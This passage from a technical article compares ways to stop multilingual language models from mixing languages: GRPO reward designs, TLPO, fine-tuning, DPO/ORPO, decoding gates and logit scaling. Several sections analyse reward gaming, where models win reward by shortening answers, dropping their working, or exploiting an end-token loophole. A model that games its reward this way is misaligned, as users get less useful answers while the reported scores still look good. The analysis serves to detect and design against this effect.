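C=0.8\,\frac{r_c}{r_t}
$$

until it has covered all of them. Optional points can then add up to 0.2. The next table compares the rewards. "Supported" is the share of responses without an unsupported sentence, and "sentences" is the average number of factual sentences.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: supported | Coverage | Sentences | Llama-8B: supported | Coverage | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
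| Before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Half support, half checklist | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |

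The detail reward restored the number of factual sentences for Qwen3-4B but not for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model from the early runs. The reward's small weight may explain why it didn't work for the Llama model. Going from 8.9 supported sentences to 19.4 adds only about 0.07 to the total reward, while a single unsupported sentence lowers it by 1. This increase in content therefore reduces the expected reward if it lowers the chance of a fully supported response by more than about seven percentage points.

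The half-and-half reward worked much better for the Llama model. It produced nearly as many fully supported responses as the support-only reward, with almost three times the coverage. For Qwen3-4B, it increased coverage but lost most of the gain in support. The checklist alone made both models write much more and make more unsupported statements.

Rewarding support alone also hurt performance on tasks the models had not trained on. The Llama model's score on CL-bench, which uses its own checklists, fell from 6.4% to 1.7%. Wang and colleagues report a similar weakness when the coverage score is multiplied by the all-or-nothing support score, because one unsupported sentence removes the credit for everything else. The penalty suggested earlier, which takes a fifth off the content score for a foreign word, is much milder.

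Shorter responses aren't always worse, though. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also used a yes-or-no reward for factual accuracy, and the number of claims in its model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly everything the model dropped was false. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, its responses were shorter but won about as often as before.

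A language reward is unlikely to shorten answers so harmlessly. About 70% of the claims in the original biographies were wrong, so the model could remove many errors without losing good content. But in Choo and colleagues' tests, nearly all words were already in an acceptable language, so when a model stops earlier, almost all the text it discards is good.

### The same responses under each reward

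Suppose a user asks in Korean for a worked solution to an arithmetic problem. Four responses have the right format:

- a 10-word response in clean Korean with the wrong answer
- a 10-word response in clean Korean with the right answer and no working
- a 200-word response with the right answer and full working, but one Ukrainian word
- the same 200-word response without the Ukrainian word.

The table scores them under the rewards described above. A response with even one foreign word fails the language check, except under the threshold reward. The length band uses the chat settings and a reference of 200 words. For the detail bonus, the short responses have one sentence, the long ones have twelve, and each clean sentence counts as supported. The checklist has five required points, including the final answer, and no optional ones.

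| Reward | 10 words, wrong | 10 words, right | 200 words, one foreign word | 200 words, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung reward | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correctness, plus threshold with floor | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correctness gating | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Correctness 1, language and format 0.2 each | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Samsung reward with length band | 0.63 | 0.63 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 if clean, plus detail bonus | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 1.26 |
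| Half language, half checklist | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| One quarter language, three quarters checklist | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The threshold reward ranks both long responses above both short ones but gives the model no reason to avoid the Ukrainian word. Gating and the larger correctness reward keep the wrong answer from winning, but under both, the bare right answer scores higher than the full solution with a foreign word and the same as the clean one, so neither reward stops the model from dropping its working.

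The length band ranks the clean solution first but still ranks both short responses above the one with a foreign word. To rank them below it, the developer would have to raise both the weight on short responses, from 0.40 to more than 2.2, and the cap. The detail bonus has the same problem because it is too small compared with the language reward.

The checklist also has to outweigh the language reward. With equal weights, the useful solution with one foreign word ranks last, below the wrong answer. It ranks above the bare right answer only when the language reward has less than about 39% of the total weight. When the language reward has a quarter of the weight, the four responses rank in the order most users would probably choose.

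Even then, the model can still gain by leaving out anything that isn't on the checklist.

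## Correcting the language without scoring whole responses

A developer can correct the language without scoring whole responses, instead of adding rewards to outweigh the gain from brevity. Choo and colleagues do this with token-level policy optimisation (TLPO), the method they had meant to compare with GRPO. Other developers train on ready-made answers, or change the token probabilities during generation without retraining the model.

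### How TLPO corrects one token

TLPO trains a model only at the position where a response first goes wrong:

1. The model writes one full response to a prompt.
2. A detector finds the first off-language token, called the confusion point. If there isn't one, the program discards the response.
3. The program takes the 16 tokens with the highest probabilities at that point as candidates.
4. After each candidate, the model writes three more tokens, and the detector checks the result. Some characters take several tokens to write, so a candidate on its own may be only a fragment.
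5. The program gives each candidate an advantage and updates the model at that position only.

The advantage of candidate $i$ depends on its reward $R_i$ and on its probability $p_i$ before the update:

$$
A_i=\frac{p_i\,(R_i-\mu)}{Z},\qquad \mu=\frac{\sum_j p_jR_j}{\sum_j p_j},\qquad Z=\sum_j\big|p_j(R_j-\mu)\big| .
$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability-weighted average reward, and $Z$ scales the advantages so that their absolute values add up to 1. Clean candidates all get the same reward, and the rest get a lower one. The exact values don't matter because they cancel out.

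Suppose a model is writing in Korean and is about to produce a Ukrainian word. With four candidates instead of 16 and rewards of +1 and −1, $\mu$ is −0.11 and $Z$ is 0.89. The last column shows what GRPO's formula would give with the plain mean and standard deviation.

| Candidate | Probability | Reward | TLPO advantage | GRPO-style advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Ukrainian token | 0.40 | −1 | −0.400 | −1 |
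| First Korean token | 0.30 | +1 | +0.375 | +1 |
| Second Korean token | 0.10 | +1 | +0.125 | +1 |
| Second Ukrainian token | 0.10 | −1 | −0.100 | −1 |

The clean candidates always share +0.5 in proportion to their probabilities, and the off-language ones share −0.5. Every confusion point therefore has the same total weight, however long the response is. The update uses a clipped objective with a KL penalty, much like GRPO's.

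For a 300-token response, TLPO generates at most 348 tokens, whereas GRPO generates 4,800 when it samples 16 responses of that length. Training with TLPO took about 6 to 10 hours per model and language on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

Few prompts contribute to the training, though. If the training prompts caused errors as often as the test prompts did, Llama-3.1-8B would have produced about 5,600 confusion points in Korean but only about 180 in Chinese. Its improvement during training would lower both numbers.

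### Whether stopping early still pays

TLPO discards a short, error-free response, so the response gets no reward, whereas GRPO could have reinforced its end token. TLPO also neither rewards nor penalizes the tokens before an error, so it doesn't train the model to avoid errors by stopping sooner.

The end token may be a loophole. It contains no foreign characters, so if it is among the 16 candidates, the rule as described would count it as clean. It would also have a small advantage over a Korean candidate, which can still fail if a foreign word follows within three tokens. Choo and colleagues don't say how they treat the end token.

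The probability weighting keeps this loophole small in most places. If the end token replaced the second Korean token in the example, with the same probability of 0.10, its advantage would be +0.125 and the model would become more likely to stop there. The end token could be that likely if the foreign word came at the start of a new sentence. In mid-sentence, its probability might be 0.001, which would make its advantage about 0.002. The GRPO-style formula would give it +1 in both cases. A developer could close the loophole by leaving the end token out of the candidates.

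Choo and colleagues don't report response lengths after TLPO training, but their two pass rates allow an indirect check that isn't possible for the GRPO run. With TLPO, the share of confused responses fell from 3.32% to 0.81%, and the share of off-language words fell from 0.08% to 0.02%. Shorter responses alone would have lowered only the first share, but both fell by about three quarters, so the improvement came mostly from fewer errors per word. The word figures are heavily rounded, and the responses may also have become somewhat shorter.

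### Results across four models and four languages

The next table compares TLPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, and with the pair-based methods DPO and ORPO. The figures are averages over the four models and four languages. Accuracy is the mean of ten tests.

| Method | Clean responses, English neutral | Accuracy | Clean responses, English an error | Accuracy |
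|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96.68% | 58.35% | 63.27% | 58.24% |
| TLPO | 99.19% | 58.08% | 77.59% | 56.17% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.14% | 50.71% | 47.20% | 50.71% |
| DPO | 98.31% | 55.94% | 72.73% | 54.60% |
| ORPO | 97.27% | 55.12% | 69.75% | 54.61% |

With English treated as neutral, supervised fine-tuning removed almost as much confusion as TLPO but lowered accuracy by nearly eight points. TLPO's accuracy lead over DPO is less reliable because it comes almost entirely from Qwen3-8B's failed Japanese run. Over the other 15 combinations of model and language, both methods average 57.4%. DPO was slightly more accurate than TLPO for Ministral and Gemma and equally accurate for Llama. TLPO has a more consistent advantage in language, especially for Gemma, where 98.55% of responses were clean, compared with 96.16% for DPO.

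TLPO lowered accuracy in eight of the 16 combinations, usually by about a point or less. The largest loss was for Llama in Arabic, from 56.10% to 53.53%. Most of that loss came from tests with Arabic answers. On school arithmetic, accuracy fell from 74.86% to 65.18% when the model had to answer in Arabic, but rose from 78.91% to 79.32% when it answered in English. The model could still do the arithmetic, so the update must have affected how it worked out or presented its answers in Arabic. Shorter working is one possible cause, and response lengths would help to test it. For Llama in Arabic, DPO lowered average accuracy much less, to 55.77%, but left more confused responses (1.60%, compared with 0.53% for TLPO).

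Treating English as an error made the task much harder. TLPO still had the highest average pass rate, but more than a fifth of its responses contained English, and its accuracy fell by two points. ORPO and DPO did better than TLPO on multiple-choice knowledge questions in the target language, where 57.86% of ORPO's responses and 55.64% of DPO's were clean, compared with 52.25% of TLPO's.

Supervised fine-tuning made models use more English. The fine-tuned models' accuracy is the same in both settings because their training answers don't depend on what counts as an error. Choo and colleagues don't describe filtering foreign characters out of those answers, so the answers may be part of why the models used more English.

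### Which parts of TLPO matter

Choo and colleagues tested variants of the method on Llama in Korean. More than 99% of responses were clean under every variant, but accuracy differed. Taking the most likely candidates worked better than sampling them at random. Among the advantage formulas, the probability-weighted one gave the highest accuracy, followed by the plain $R-\mu$. The GRPO-style version, which divides by the standard deviation, gave the lowest.

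They note that this agrees with the argument by Liu, Chen and colleagues for dropping the standard deviation in Dr. GRPO. But the best version still normalises each confusion point using $Z$, so the result favours replacing the standard deviation and doesn't show that training works best without normalisation. If one of 16 candidates is off-language, the GRPO-style formula gives it an advantage of −3.87, while the off-language total under TLPO stays at −0.5.

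They intended the weighting to preserve the relative probabilities of the valid tokens, but it may work for a different reason. In a simplified model where an update can change each token's logit separately, the weighting doesn't quite preserve them. The first Korean token in the example is pushed up three times as much as the second, so the ratio of their probabilities rises above three to one, whereas equal advantages would keep it the same. The weighting more likely helps because most of the 16 candidates have very small probabilities, and with equal advantages much of the update would go to tokens that the model would hardly ever write.

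Accuracy also depends on the number of candidates. With four, it fell 4.4 points from its level before training, compared with 2.6 points with eight, 1.29 with 12 and less than one with 16 or more. The language pass rate hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only that rate would see no reason to use more than four candidates.

A correction also affects tokens outside the candidate set. In an experiment with eight candidates, three of them off-language, the update lowered the probabilities of seven other off-language tokens that had received no training signal. Choo and colleagues suggest that the model has components specific to each language, so suppressing some of a language's tokens makes the rest less likely. This would help explain how a few hundred corrections could change a model's behaviour.

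TLPO can correct only errors that a program can locate, so it can't fix an answer that is unhelpful as a whole. It also can't detect whether the model becomes less useful as the model learns to avoid foreign words.

### Training on given answers

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a reference answer, including the end token. This teaches the model to stop where the reference answers stop, so its responses get shorter if those answers are shorter than its own, even though the training doesn't reward brevity. Choo and colleagues used the answers in Bactrian-X but didn't compare their lengths with the models' responses.

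The pass-rate check is ambiguous here. Averaged over all models, the share of confused responses fell from 3.32% to 0.86%, while the share of off-language words stayed at 0.08%. This pattern is expected from a model that only writes less, but a few long, badly confused responses can also produce it. On Chinese knowledge questions, 1.17% of the fine-tuned Gemma's responses were confused, but 1.33% of all its words were off-language, so the confused responses must have been longer than average. For Llama, both shares fell by about four fifths, which suggests real improvement.

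Accuracy also changed inconsistently. Gemma fell from 77.25% to 24.65% on school arithmetic in English but rose from 21.24% to 38.91% on MATH, a harder test. A general loss of knowledge probably would not produce this pattern, but a change in the length of the answers or in how they present the result could.

### Training on pairs of responses

For each pair of responses, DPO minimises

$$
-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right),
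$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. The model can reduce this loss by making the preferred response more likely or the rejected one less likely. ORPO combines a similar comparison with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response, and it needs no reference model.

Such pairs can favour brevity, because every word risks a language error and clean responses therefore tend to be shorter. Choo and colleagues don't mention matching the lengths in their pairs, so the pairs may have had this bias. But they stayed the same throughout training, whereas GRPO compares new responses from the model, so once the model starts to write less, the next responses compared are shorter too.

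Some of the DPO results point to longer responses. After training, 2.88% of Ministral's answers to Arabic knowledge questions contained off-language text, but 5.38% of all the words were off-language, up from 0.38% before training. Even if those answers were entirely off-language, they must have averaged nearly twice the normal length.

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, built preference pairs that were less prone to length bias. In their main training set of about 10,000 examples, the preferred answer was in Korean and the rejected one was its English counterpart, so both had much the same content. They also discarded pairs whose length ratio fell outside 0.4 to 2.0. The remaining pairs can still differ considerably in length, but the rejected answer is no longer the longer one merely because longer answers have more chances to slip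 into the wrong language.

Lee and colleagues trained SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo2-7B and tested them at several temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. At the highest temperature, 1.2, only 7.5% of the original OLMo2's responses were more than 90% Korean. ORPO raised this to 99.0%, DPO to 94.4% and supervised fine-tuning to 99.1%. On this measure, ORPO's penalty for unwanted languages added nothing to supervised fine-tuning, although Lee and colleagues argue that models need an explicit penalty. The penalty did make the trained model assign much lower probabilities to mixed-language text.

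Lee and colleagues found that ORPO caused no measurable loss of accuracy on a Korean multiple-choice test, but they don't report response lengths. Such a test is poorly suited to detecting shorter answers, because a correct choice needs very little text. Zhang and colleagues found that ORPO lowered accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test from 61.4% to 57.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.1% to 43.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

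### Blocking off-language tokens during generation

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba developed the Language Confusion Gate, a small network that reads the model's internal state before each token and predicts which scripts are acceptable. It doesn't change the model's weights. It sorts the vocabulary into Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, and a fourth group for everything else. If a likely token belongs to a script that the gate rejects, the program blocks that script for one step.

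The gate learns from the model's own predictions, corrected for a bias toward widely used languages. Tokens from these languages tend to have larger output vectors, which raises their scores. Dividing each score by the size of its token's vector removes this advantage, and the scripts that remain among the top candidates become the gate's training targets. Training used about 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages.

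On translations that should contain no Latin letters, the gate lowered the share of Qwen3-8B's responses with stray Latin text from 12.1% to 2.0%, and the share with stray Chinese or Japanese from 4.5% to 0.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures fell from 8.4% to 2.9% and from 3.0% to 0.4%. Translation quality stayed the same or improved slightly.

The gate also blocks some legitimate English, allowing 86.7% of the English terms that human reviewers had judged natural. On sentences whose reference translations contain Latin letters, the share of Qwen3-8B's responses with such letters fell from 46.34% to 25.90%. The gate never blocks the fourth group, which includes both Korean and Ukrainian, so it wouldn't stop Llama from putting Ukrainian words into a Korean answer.

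Blocking tokens can make an early stop slightly more likely. The gate never blocks symbols, and the end token presumably counts as one. If the blocked tokens had a total probability $m$, an end token with probability $h$ rises to

$$
h'=\frac{h}{1-m}.
$$

With $m=0.5$, a 0.1% chance of stopping becomes 0.2%. The increase happens only at the few positions where the gate intervenes, and the model doesn't learn from it, so responses can't keep getting shorter as they did under GRPO. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure length, but their BLEU translation score stayed stable. BLEU penalises output shorter than the reference, so this is some evidence that responses didn't get much shorter.

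### Changing token probabilities without training

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothie-Qwen*, make a permanent change to the model instead. They multiply the output weights of Chinese tokens by a factor $S$, usually 0.5, which halves those tokens' logits. Some tokens are fragments that can form Chinese characters only in combination with others. These get a milder factor:

$$
S=1-(1-S_{\min})\,\frac{\log\!\big(1+(k-1)\,\rho\big)}{\log k}.
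$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of sampled combinations in which the fragment forms a Chinese character, $S_{\min}$ is the smallest scaling factor, and $k$ controls the shape of the curve. With $S_{\min}=0.5$ and $k=10$, a fragment with $\rho=0.12$ has its logit multiplied by 0.84. Halving a negative logit makes a token more likely, but Ji and colleagues found that Chinese tokens overwhelmingly had positive logits.

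They report that the method suppresses more than 95% of unintended Chinese, but this figure comes from 1,000 prompts that requested the Chinese translation of a Korean word. The modified Qwen2.5-Coder-14B avoided Chinese in 95% of these cases, up from 19%. On ordinary Korean exam questions, the original model already scored 99.5% and 99.0% for avoiding Chinese, which left almost nothing to fix. The change also can't distinguish a legitimate request for Chinese from an error. When a user asked for the numbers one to three in Chinese, the modified model gave the pronunciations without the characters.

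Smoothie-Qwen doesn't change the end token's weight, so stopping becomes more likely only where Chinese tokens would otherwise have had substantial probability. Accuracy on two sets of Korean multiple-choice questions changed by one point or less, but Ji and colleagues don't report response lengths.

A newer method, from *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng, 2026), adds 5 to the logit of every token in the target language, as well as to numbers, special characters and the end token. Each boosted token becomes about 148 times as likely relative to the unboosted ones, while the ratios among boosted tokens stay the same. An adaptive version applies the boost only when the most likely token in the boosted group and the most likely token outside it have similar probabilities.

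The developer needs to boost the end token along with the Korean tokens to keep response length stable. Where the model already gives nearly all its probability to Korean, boosting both together changes almost nothing. Boosting only the Korean tokens would make stopping nearly 150 times less likely, and responses would become too long.

When summarizing Korean news, Llama 3 8B responded in the wrong language 27.27% of the time with an explicit instruction to write in Korean. The method lowered that share to 10.36%. The basic version didn't slow generation, while the adaptive one cut its speed by about 27%. Ukarapol and colleagues also tried both versions on Qwen3-4B, which had made no such errors. They report no loss of quality, but in their Hindi results the overlap with reference summaries fell from 21.58% to 16.57% under the basic version. They don't give the lengths of the summaries,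 so it's unclear whether a change in length contributed to the drop.
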